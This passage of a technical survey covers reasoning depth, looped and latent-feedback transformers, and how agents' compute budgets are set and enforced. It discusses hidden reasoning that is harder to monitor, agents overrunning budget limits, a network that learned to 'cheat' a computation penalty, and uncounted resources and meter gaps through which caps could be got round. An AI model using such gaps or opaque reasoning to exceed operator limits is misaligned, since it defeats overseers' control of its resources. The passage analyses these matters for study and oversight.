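### Serial questions and shallow ones

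If serial depth is what holds models back, written reasoning should help most with questions that need many dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this on three open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could reason for up to 2,048 tokens in the other. The table gives the range across the three models.

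| Benchmark | What it tests | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 14–40% | 74–94% | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5–32% | 63–87% | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 69–82% | 71–84% | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 82–95% | 86–95% | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 52–74% | 46–85% | −29 to +23 |

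The pattern also appears within a single benchmark, which is better evidence because the questions are otherwise alike. On GSM8K, the largest model's direct answers were right 54% of the time when the solution took one calculation, 18% when it took four to six, and 7% when it took seven or more. With written reasoning, the model's accuracy stayed above 90% in all three groups. The group with seven or more calculations has only 14 problems, but the four-to-six group has 294.

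Memorization doesn't explain why written reasoning helps so much in mathematics. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the same problems, and written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points. It made little difference on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but those results are harder to interpret because direct answers were already so accurate that they left little room for improvement, and the models may have seen many of the questions in training.

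A model that writes 2,048 tokens also does far more total computation than one that writes 32, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more sequential steps from that of more computation overall. In Greenblatt's filler test, extra computation without extra depth gave Opus 4.5 a small gain in mathematics, so the much larger gain from writing probably comes mainly from the sequential steps. This is only limited evidence, because the two studies used different models and problems, and Kurtulush's study didn't compare filler with reasoning of equal length.

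Chen, Peng and Wu's bound on chains of look-ups, which inspired the experiment, would apply to the smallest of these models only if the prompt's length were a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The benchmarks use a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, so the experiment doesn't test the bound. The models have difficulty at seven calculations for practical reasons, such as what their layers learned to do in training.

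### Learning when to stop

All the models discussed so far apply a fixed number of layers to each token. Designers have long tried to vary the amount of computation with the difficulty of the input. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) did this for recurrent networks, which normally update their internal state once per input. Graves let the network repeat the update and added a halting unit, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network moves on to the next input once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If the unit outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network moves on after three updates.

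Training alone would not keep the number of steps down. Without a penalty, Graves explains, the network tends to continue as long as it can, because more steps help it avoid errors. Training therefore minimized

prediction error + *τ* × computation time,

where the researcher picks *τ*. Graves also set a hard maximum of 100 steps. The researcher thus chose the price of a step and the maximum, training produced the stopping rule, and the input determined how many steps the network took. On a task that required deciding whether a list of up to 64 values contained an odd number of ones, a network without this mechanism was wrong almost 40% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With a low enough penalty, the error fell below 5%.

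In one version of the time penalty, the halting outputs were probabilities of stopping, and the penalty was based on the expected number of steps. The network learned to run many steps while keeping the penalty small. Suppose the unit outputs 0.98 at the first step, 0 at each of the next eight and 1 at the tenth. The first output is just under the threshold, so the network runs all ten steps, but the penalty counts only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The last step should then count for only 2% of the result, but the network offset this by making its values at that step very large. Graves calls this a way to "cheat", and avoided it by basing the penalty on the actual number of steps plus a remainder.

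This is a clear case of optimization exploiting a mismatch between a resource and the measurement meant to track it, though it happened during training and the network had no plan to get around anything.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has two layers at the start, a looped block of four in the middle and two at the end. With *r* loops, a token passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, which is 8 for one loop and 132 for 32 loops.

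During training, the number of loops varied randomly from batch to batch, averaging about 32, so that the model would work with many different values. Whoever runs the trained model chooses the number. On ARC-Challenge, the model scored 24% with one loop and 38% with 32. On GSM8K, where it also wrote out its steps, its score rose from 0% to at least 35%. The number of useful loops depends on the task. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the model needed only about eight. Its ARC-Challenge score levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, but kept improving up to about 32 loops when the prompt contained 25 or more examples.

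Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives this network a depth of roughly 650 steps with one loop, 10,700 with 32 and 21,000 with 64, for a text of 4,096 tokens. An operator can therefore take a small model from very shallow to deeper than any open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text by changing only the number of loops, although the extra loops may add little on a given task. They also take time and memory because, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, each loop is another full pass through the block, and standard software stores separate attention data for every loop.

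Geiping and colleagues also tried a stopping rule that needed no extra training. After each loop, the software compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those from the previous loop, and stops looping once they differ by less than a set threshold. On a conversation benchmark, the rule lowered the score only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. It measures whether the prediction has settled, not how hard people would find the question. Questions about moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more loops than high-school mathematics questions.

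### Feeding hidden states back

Other designs keep the number of layers per pass but feed the internal numbers from one pass into the next. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes software that feeds the model's last hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The model later returns to writing text. Each "continuous thought" is one pass, so six in a row make the chain of hidden computation about six times as long as in a single pass.

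Hao and colleagues tried two ways to end the hidden stage, either training a classifier to recognize when the model had thought enough or fixing the number of thoughts in advance. Both worked about equally well, so they mostly used the fixed number. They could change this number after training without changing the weights, and accuracy rose as they increased it on a logic task that takes up to six steps.

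*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a word at every pass and feeds the hidden state back together with the word. The feedback adds less than 1% to the work per token. In a one-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 68% to 71%, or to 73% when the software also ran the prompt through the network a second time. The operator can choose any of these modes with the same weights. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by also letting shallow parts of the network read the outputs of deeper parts from the previous token.

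Wang and colleagues write that their design adds no serial depth in decoding as the text grows, while Sheffield and colleagues list it among the designs that increase depth most. Both are right, because they count different chains. Suppose a network with Gemma 3 27B's depth of 11,662 steps per pass writes 10,000 tokens. The whole calculation has at most about 117 million dependent steps, with or without the feedback. Without it, every chain must pass through a readable word after at most 11,662 steps, whereas with it a chain can stay in hidden states for all 117 million.

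Experiments can help show whether a model's hidden states are readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a block of text all at once and revises it in up to 48 passes, carrying hidden vectors from each pass to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if those vectors are treated as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are treated as readable. They then replaced the vectors with versions built from at most eight likely words per position, and the model performed as well as before. At the strictest settings that didn't reduce performance, many of those words were guesses at the final text, which favours the lower figure for this model.

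### Who sets the number of steps

| Design | Who sets the maximum | What ends the process sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time | The researcher | A halting unit shaped by training |
| Looped transformer | The operator | A threshold the operator may switch on |
| Continuous thoughts | The developer or operator | A trained classifier, if there is one |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The operator, through the maximum output length | The model's own end token |
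| DiffusionGemma | The developer or operator | A rule that checks whether the draft has settled |

Depth is a configured limit if whoever runs the model can adjust it without changing the weights. Reusing layers doesn't by itself make depth configurable, because a network that always runs the same 60 layers twice has a fixed depth, just like one with 120 separate layers.

An operator who raises the number of loops gets useful depth from the model only if training has prepared it to use them. In an earlier training run by Geiping and colleagues, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Wang and colleagues trained a network with at most two passes, and it became unstable when they ran more. Mixing in just 3% of batches with three passes made it stable through at least 30.

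A stopping rule lets the model influence how much of its compute allowance it uses without changing the maximum, much as a model can write a longer or shorter answer within its output limit. If the operator relies on the maximum to limit compute, the rule gives the model no way to exceed it. If the operator sets a generous maximum and relies on early stopping to keep use low, the text the model reads and writes can affect how well this works, because the number of loops depends on that text. An agent that writes its own notes and prompts therefore has some indirect influence on how long later passes take. None of these experiments tested whether a model would use this influence deliberately.

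The full-bandwidth design gives a model more direct control over the depth of its unwritten reasoning. Each further token lengthens the hidden chain, so the model can reason more deeply by continuing to write, up to the maximum output length. If the number of continuous thoughts is fixed, the model cannot change the length of a single hidden stage.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Who sets the depth became a public question in September 2026, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026), a Chinese business news item, traces the story to a September 1 report in The Information that OpenAI might be using looped transformers. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* describes the same report more strongly, as saying that Astra does use looped transformers and that this design could hide some or all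 of the model's reasoning. Both are secondhand accounts of unnamed sources.

OpenAI's own statement is narrower. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not made GPT-4's depth public, and Pachocki didn't explain in that statement how the company counts depth.

The press reports and the statement can both be true. Looping 60 layers twice gives the depth of an ordinary 120-layer network, so a looped Astra could easily be no more than twice as deep as GPT-4. The statement rules out a very deep loop, such as one that made Astra ten times as deep as GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

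Astra's behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the architecture as a rumour. In the Chinese translation of the article, Raschka argues that Astra writes shorter reasoning because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be part of why the reasoning became harder to monitor, but they call the cause unclear.

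If Astra does loop, these sources also don't show whether it uses the same number of loops for every request. A fixed number would make its depth an architectural limit. If the number changes with the reasoning-effort setting, its depth is a configured limit, and an agent that can alter its harness's requests could raise that limit.

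## Experiments that add tools or set a budget

A tool can carry out steps that a model would otherwise have to work through in its layers or in text. Some of the clearest evidence on whether tools remove a limit in practice comes from a 2025 dispute over a simple puzzle, which began as an argument about whether models can reason.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with *n* discs stacked on one of them in order of size. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing a disc on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disc, the player has to move the other *n* − 1 discs to the spare peg, and then move them all again to put them back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, and 15 take 32,767.

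In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models had no tools, could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and had to list every move. They did well with a few discs, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning as discs were added, leaving most of their token allowance unused. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

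Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the obstacle was the length of the answer. The comment, written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates ten tokens per move. The table applies that estimate to the 64,000-token allowance.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
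| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The output limit would make even a perfect player fail at 13 discs or more, and the Apple team later dropped all puzzles with more than 12. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the list of moves takes up 4% of the allowance. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first failure in an eight-disc solution typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models stopped early without being cut off. One output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Stopping early may account for some of the failures on longer puzzles, but it would be the model's own behavior rather than an effect of the output limit.

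*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that small random errors accumulate. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle with labels shuffled so that a memorized solution would not help. As the number of requested moves grew, accuracy fell in the way the error model predicts.

This can look like a sudden collapse even if the model's skill at a single move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, out of at most 25 attempts. If each move had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would be about 99.3%. The model would then solve 43% of seven-disc puzzles but only 3% of nine-disc puzzles, because each extra disc roughly squares the success rate.

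A constant error rate doesn't explain every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, so the errors can't come from that randomness alone. Still, accumulating errors explain the eight-disc failures better than the output allowance does. The allowance is a configured limit that an operator could raise, but raising it would not have made the individual moves more reliable.

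### Letting a computer make the moves

Lawsen asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 discs. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, less than a sixtieth of what listing every move would take, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models didn't have to generate any of the 32,767 moves themselves, because running the function would do that.

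Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*. They gave the Apple puzzles to four models under four conditions, with five attempts at each puzzle size. The results for DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi were as follows.

| Condition | What carries out the moves | 5 discs | 7 discs | 9 discs | 13 discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
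| Code that the model works through in text | The model | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Scratchpad for notes between replies | The model | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Code that Python runs | The computer | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare, because the model writes code in both but a computer runs it only in the fourth. All four models failed every puzzle with nine or more discs in the first three conditions and solved every one with Python. So the obstacle in this puzzle was executing the solution, and the tool removed it.

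The scratchpad let a model spread its answer over up to five replies and keep notes between them, which relaxes the output limit without adding a computer. It didn't help with nine discs, where the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. External memory may work better for models that have learned to use it. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained recurrent models to use simple memory and search tools. With the search tool, the models solved logic problems on graphs of 1,000 nodes, far larger than any in training.

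With Python, failures also stopped depending on puzzle size in Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks. At every size, the two reasoning models solved 5 out of 5, and the other two solved 1 and 2. A correct program works for any number of blocks, so the difficulty was in writing one.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single line have to swap places. No model solved any of the tested sizes, even with Python. Three checkers on each side allow only 140 arrangements, which a short search program could check instantly, so the models had all the computation they needed.

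The River Crossing results are best left out of the comparison. Song and colleagues report that, with the Apple team's boat sizes, DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved 4 out of 5 puzzles with as many as 13 pairs of travellers. Lawsen points out that no solution exists for more than five pairs if the boat holds three people, so either the boat was larger or the solution check was faulty.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because solving the puzzle with a program reveals little about how a model reasons, just as using integration software reveals little about how well a student understands calculus. That is a good reason if the aim is to study the network, but an agent with a Python tool can still solve the 15-disc puzzle.

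### Later models, and repetition without a solver

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on nine puzzles with models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy still dropped sharply past a certain size in each puzzle, often by more than 50%. The newest models tested are no longer current, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to today's models. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports a similar result for tasks where one wrong step ruins the answer, with a threshold of roughly 19 to 31 steps, and recommends handing such tasks to tools.

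Utsho and colleagues interpret a sudden drop in performance as a sign of fragile shortcuts, because they expected a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi multiplies the chance of success at every move, which gives a sudden drop even for a model that follows the algorithm with rare slips. How suddenly performance drops therefore can't show whether a model follows the algorithm or relies on shortcuts.

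A harness can also make the steps reliable without a solver program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a harness that split the 20-disc puzzle into 1,048,575 one-move tasks. For each move, it queried the model repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes, discarding replies that looked unreliable. The full solution contained no errors.

To see why voting works so well, suppose each reply is right 99% of the time and errors are independent. Without voting, a run would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. If the harness keeps asking until one answer leads by four votes, a wrong answer wins at most about once in 96 million moves, so the full solution has about a 99% chance of being perfect. This takes a little over four million calls to the model, so the practical limit becomes how many calls somebody will pay for.

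### Millions of items on a small token budget

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of working on a much larger scale. The researchers gave ten models three jobs of 2.6 to 5.6 million items each, such as judging how well a product fits a shopper's search. In one condition, the model answered a sample of 1,000 items one at a time, without tools. In the other, the same model worked as an agent with a shell, Python and a graphics processor (GPU), and had to deliver answers for all the items. It had ten hours and five million tokens, after which the harness ended the run. In the product job, the token budget came to about two tokens per item, far too few for the model to read every item.

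The agents therefore had to move the work from tokens to other computation, by writing a program or training a small model. On the product job, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.609 out of 1 when it answered item by item, but answering the full set that way would have cost an estimated $17,273. As an agent, it scored 0.499 for $26.28, which is about 82% of the score at roughly 1/657 of the cost. These costs cover tokens and not GPU time, but ten hours of GPU rental would be small compared with $17,273.

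In 48 of the 60 agent runs, the agent scored clearly below what the same model had achieved item by item. On a job extracting product details, GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 item by item, but as agents they scored 0.405 and 0.154. A fixed script that labelled a sample of items with an inexpensive model and trained a small model on the labels beat the agents in 31 of the 60 runs. The conditions differ in budget as well as tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of running code. It does show that an agent under a tight token cap can still process millions of items if it finds a good way to use its other resources.

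### What longer runs buy

If tools turn a limit on steps into a limit on time or money, the value of a larger budget depends on how well agents use it. In *RE-Bench*, an early comparison, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program faster, to 61 human experts and to agents built on the 2024 models o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

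The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. For people, that could mean four experts working eight hours each, so the comparison measures repeated attempts more than long runs. The agents submitted new solutions over ten times as fast as people did, but they gained less from extra time. The models are too old for the crossover point to be good evidence about current agents.

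The way an agent organizes its work affects how much it gains from a larger budget. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that separates a controller from workers. In each cycle, the controller reviews what the run has established, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and sends one to the workers. A simpler agent with the same workers and budget chose each action in a single call.

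On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, each system could make up to 1,200 model calls. With GPT-5.5, the new harness passed 71.5% of the tests on average, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent and 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex. The new harness kept improving as the budget increased across the range tested, while the simpler agent levelled off. At small budgets, the controller's own calls could use more of the budget than their benefit justified. Because the budget limits calls rather than tokens, two systems with the same budget may still do different amounts of computation.

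In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to work within budgets stated in the prompt. The agents generally solved more tasks when they used more tokens, steps or calls to other software. With generous budgets, the better training methods often reached similar success rates, because the budget no longer limited the agents.

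Some agents leave most of a budget unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer difficult questions by searching the web. When they raised the limit from 10 searches to 100, accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 12.6%, and the agent used about 14 searches on average. It stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. Fewer than 1% of the questions took more than 50 calls, so an agent like this would gain almost nothing from a limit of 1,000.

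### Telling an agent what it has left

Liu and colleagues then added a Budget Tracker, a short message after each tool result giving the number of calls used and remaining. The first message also advises the agent on how to search when the budget is high or low. The run ends when the agent gives its answer or uses up its allowance for any tool.

With a budget of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on those questions from 12.6% to 14.6%. That difference is small for an average of three runs, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. With the tracker and a budget of only 10 calls per tool, the agent got 12.8% right for 6.8 cents a question, while the plain agent with 100 calls got 12.6% right for 9.9 cents.

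The harness stopped these agents from exceeding their budget, so the experiment measures how well an agent uses a budget, not whether it would have kept to one voluntarily.

### Predicting the cost of a task

An agent that misjudges how much of its budget a task will use can't plan well even if it knows how much it has left. Lin and colleagues' BAGEN tests an agent's forecasts of its usage separately from its work on the task. The researchers record an agent doing a task with no budget constraint, then replay the record up to each turn and ask the same model how much more it will need. The model has to give a lower and an upper estimate or declare the task impossible. Asking during the original run would have used extra tokens and changed the usage that the model was trying to predict.

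Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments. The models forecast internal budgets for box-pushing puzzles, web research and software repairs, and external budgets for a simulated warehouse that they ran for 24 weeks. In all 20 pairings of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In failed runs, after using 60% of the budget, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time. Most warnings came only in the last fifth of the run.

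Late warnings that a task is impossible waste tokens. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from about 26% to 90%. It helped less with the range, which contained the true value at most 47% of the time.

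The models that were best at the tasks were not always the best forecasters. On web research, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but its predicted range contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lin and colleagues give the same correlation, about 0.35 (where 1 is a perfect correlation), for several pairs of measures, including task success with range accuracy and task success with feasibility judgment.

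That number is weak evidence. The warehouse has no success rate, so only 15 of the 20 combinations can be correlated with task success. Their published results give a correlation of about 0.44 between task success and the accuracy of the ranges. With 15 points, any value below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The late warnings and the consistent optimism are better supported.

### Six problems and one allowance

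Agents often have several tasks and a single quota. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once under one shared budget, with 50 sets of problems each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Without tools, the budget was a maximum number of output tokens, which was also stated in the prompt. With tools, it was a maximum number of actions, and the software blocked any further actions once the model reached it.

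The researchers first measured how much each model used without a budget, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that. They also ran every problem separately at several budget levels. From those results they calculated the best possible division of the shared budget, and compared the score it would give with the model's actual score on the six problems together. The calculated score was higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and equal in the other.

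Some gap was almost certain, because the calculation uses hindsight about which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each one takes. Why the models missed problems is more informative. When the budget was 20% of their usual consumption, they mostly failed because they had used it up on other problems. At 80%, they more often stopped after partial progress. So the same models can use too much of the budget on one problem and give up too soon on another, and a larger budget corrects only the first mistake.

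### Why agents overrun a limit in the prompt

Lamb and colleagues gave agents a budget but, during the test, did not stop or penalize them for exceeding it. The agents used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and did everyday tasks in simulated apps by writing Python over many turns. At every turn, the prompt included the total budget and the amount left, in tokens, steps or calls to the apps. The researchers recorded how often agents finished within the budget and how often they also solved the task.

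Before the extra training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of the runs at every budget size. With 36 steps, it solved 37% of the tasks in time, and the smaller model solved 19%. Both models could see how much of their budget remained, so they didn't fail for lack of that information.

A number in a prompt has no effect on computation unless the model has learned to act on it. Ordinary training gives it little reason to, as the rewards for a budget of ten steps show:

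| Result | Reward for solving the task only | No reward over budget | Penalty over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 9 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed in 9 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved in 12 steps | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Failed in 12 steps | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first column of rewards, a solution in 12 steps earns the same reward as one in 9. Agents trained that way often went over budget, even though they saw the same budget messages as the others. The other two columns give less reward for overspending, and agents trained with rewards like these stayed within budget much more often. This was also true for budgets they had not seen in training and, without further training, for a different set of assistant tasks. The penalty of −1 generally gave the best compliance but led to somewhat fewer successes, possibly because agents became too cautious near the limit.

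Token budgets have an added difficulty because the prompt updates the balance only between turns, while everything the model writes during a turn counts, including its reasoning. A model with 500 tokens left can write 2,000 before its next action and overrun the budget before the next update. The optimism that Lin and colleagues found would make this more likely, since a model that predicts it will finish soon has no reason to be brief. No training method produced perfect compliance.

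Agents solved more tasks within budget when training let them overspend without reward than when the software cut them off at the limit. On average, the agents that could overspend fell 3.3 percentage points short of the best method, and those that were cut off fell 7.6 points short. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agents that could overspend learned from the steps after the limit, which the others never took. An operator may therefore want to withhold reward for overspending during training and impose a hard stop in use.

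### Overrunning a budget and enlarging it

An agent that takes 12 steps when the prompt allows 10 has failed to plan or ignored an instruction, but it has not changed anything that enforces the budget. To try to enlarge an enforced budget, an agent has to take a separate action, such as editing the setting or starting work that the meter doesn't count. Most of these experiments gave the agent no way to do that.

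| Study | Budget | What happens at the limit | Opening for a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Calls to each tool | The run ends | None provided |
| Lin and colleagues | Tokens, turns or warehouse resources | The limit affects how the forecast is scored | None, since the model only forecasts |
| Wang and colleagues | Output tokens or actions | Writing ends or actions are blocked | An action counts as one, whatever it computes |
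| Lamb and colleagues | Tokens, steps or app calls | The agent can continue | None needed |
| Sonthalia and colleagues | Tokens and hours | The run ends | Programs and the GPU use no tokens, and the rules allow them |

The low compliance of Lamb and colleagues' untrained models is therefore poor evidence that agents would tamper with a cap. When the harness stops an agent, the agent's perfect compliance is no evidence that it wouldn't tamper. Forecasting skill doesn't show whether an agent would tamper either. An agent that can tell early that its budget is too small might ask for more, give up or look for a way around the limit, but BAGEN lets it only report the problem.

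Two of the studies come closer, because their agents could get more done without exceeding the budget. Sonthalia and colleagues' agents moved work from tokens to a GPU, as their assignment required. Lamb and colleagues' agents had step budgets, and the prompt advised them to combine several app calls in one step. Agents from three of the training methods learned to do this more when the budget was smaller, making about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained only to solve the task made about one call per step at either budget.

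This is leverage through an unmetered resource, and here it was harmless and encouraged. The training needed only a reward for finishing in few steps, which suggests that rewarding an agent for staying under a meter can also teach it to use resources the meter doesn't count. An experiment testing whether an agent would do this against its instructions would need a cap that stops useful work, a workaround the agent can find, and a clear rule against using that workaround.

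## How outside caps are enforced and what they fail to count

A cap limits only the computation that its meter counts, and most agents work under several meters that count different things. For example, an agent that trains a small model on a rented cluster is subject to the token limit on each reply, the harness's counters, the operating system's limits, the cluster's scheduler and the model provider's billing system.

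### What stops the work at each layer

A reply ends when it reaches its maximum number of tokens. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists this as a normal outcome, not an error. The request succeeds, and the response contains the text generated so far and a label giving the reason it ended. A harness that reads the label can ask the model to continue, but one that ignores it could mistake a partial program for a complete one.

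Counters in the harness cover a whole run. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can stop a run after a set number of turns, output tokens or total tokens. Turns are a poor measure of cost because one turn may contain ten tokens or ten thousand. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a loop of repeated attempts in harnesses that limited only the number of rounds. With a model that wrote long replies, overspending reached about 14 times the intended cap of half a cent.

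Harnesses also differ in what they let an agent do at the limit. Sonthalia and colleagues' harness ended 21 of 60 runs at the token cap, eight of them before the agent had delivered the required file. When the researchers repeated the 21 runs without the stop, Claude Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929. Wang and colleagues' harness instead blocked further problem-solving actions but still let the agent hand in its answers. This second design seems better for most work, though it leaves a few operations uncounted.

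The operating system counts what programs use on its own machine. On Linux, an administrator can limit a process's processor time to a set number of seconds, after which the kernel kills it. A process can lower its own limit but needs special privileges to raise it. The kernel counts each process separately, so administrators use a control group to limit a program together with everything it starts. A group's processor quota slows the group down without ending it. For example, a quota of 50 milliseconds in every 100 gives the group half a processor core, so an hour of single-core work takes two hours. If the group reaches its memory limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. If the group reaches its limit on the number of processes, the kernel refuses to start another.

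A cluster scheduler decides when and where jobs run on a shared set of machines. In Slurm, which many research clusters use, users request processors and memory for a job and set a time limit. The job waits until those resources are free. When its time runs out, Slurm signals its processes to stop and by default kills any that remain after 30 seconds. An account can also have a total allowance of processor-minutes. Slurm normally starts jobs as long as some of the allowance is left, and kills running jobs if the allowance runs out. In a stricter mode, it starts a job only if the allowance covers the job's full time limit.

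The provider's billing system counts money. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for its three standard customer tiers. Once a customer reaches the cap, requests fail until the next month begins or the customer gets a higher limit. Customers can also set their own lower limit. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a similar cap, which is off by default.

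Some settings that look like caps only send a message. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), OpenAI's spend alerts do not stop requests, and customers have to switch on a separate hard limit to stop them. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that every pay-by-use service should have a hard cap by default, because an email sent at midnight doesn't stop spending while its recipient is asleep. A hard cap can make a business's applications fail, but Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. Cloud companies have begun to offer such caps for ordinary computing too. Google Cloud introduced one in July 2026, and Amazon's AWS followed in September with a monthly limit that pauses a project, at first for a limited number of customers.

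### Checking before and checking afterwards

A meter can check a call against the cap before the call starts, or wait until the call finishes and add up the compute it used. To check beforehand, the meter has to reserve the most compute the call could use, because nobody knows yet how long the reply will be. When the call finishes, the meter records the compute actually used and releases the rest of the reservation.

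Suppose a harness has a cap of $1 and starts 20 calls at the same time, each of which can cost up to $0.40.

| Method | Calls that start at once | Most they can cost | Most they can exceed the cap by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the cost when a call finishes | 20 | $8.00 | $7.00 |
| Reserve $0.40 before a call starts | 2 | $0.80 | $0 |

With the first method, the recorded total is still zero when the harness checks the twentieth call, so it lets all 20 through. If $0.99 were already on record, they could exceed the cap by $7.99. In general, the overshoot is less than

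*k* × *m*,

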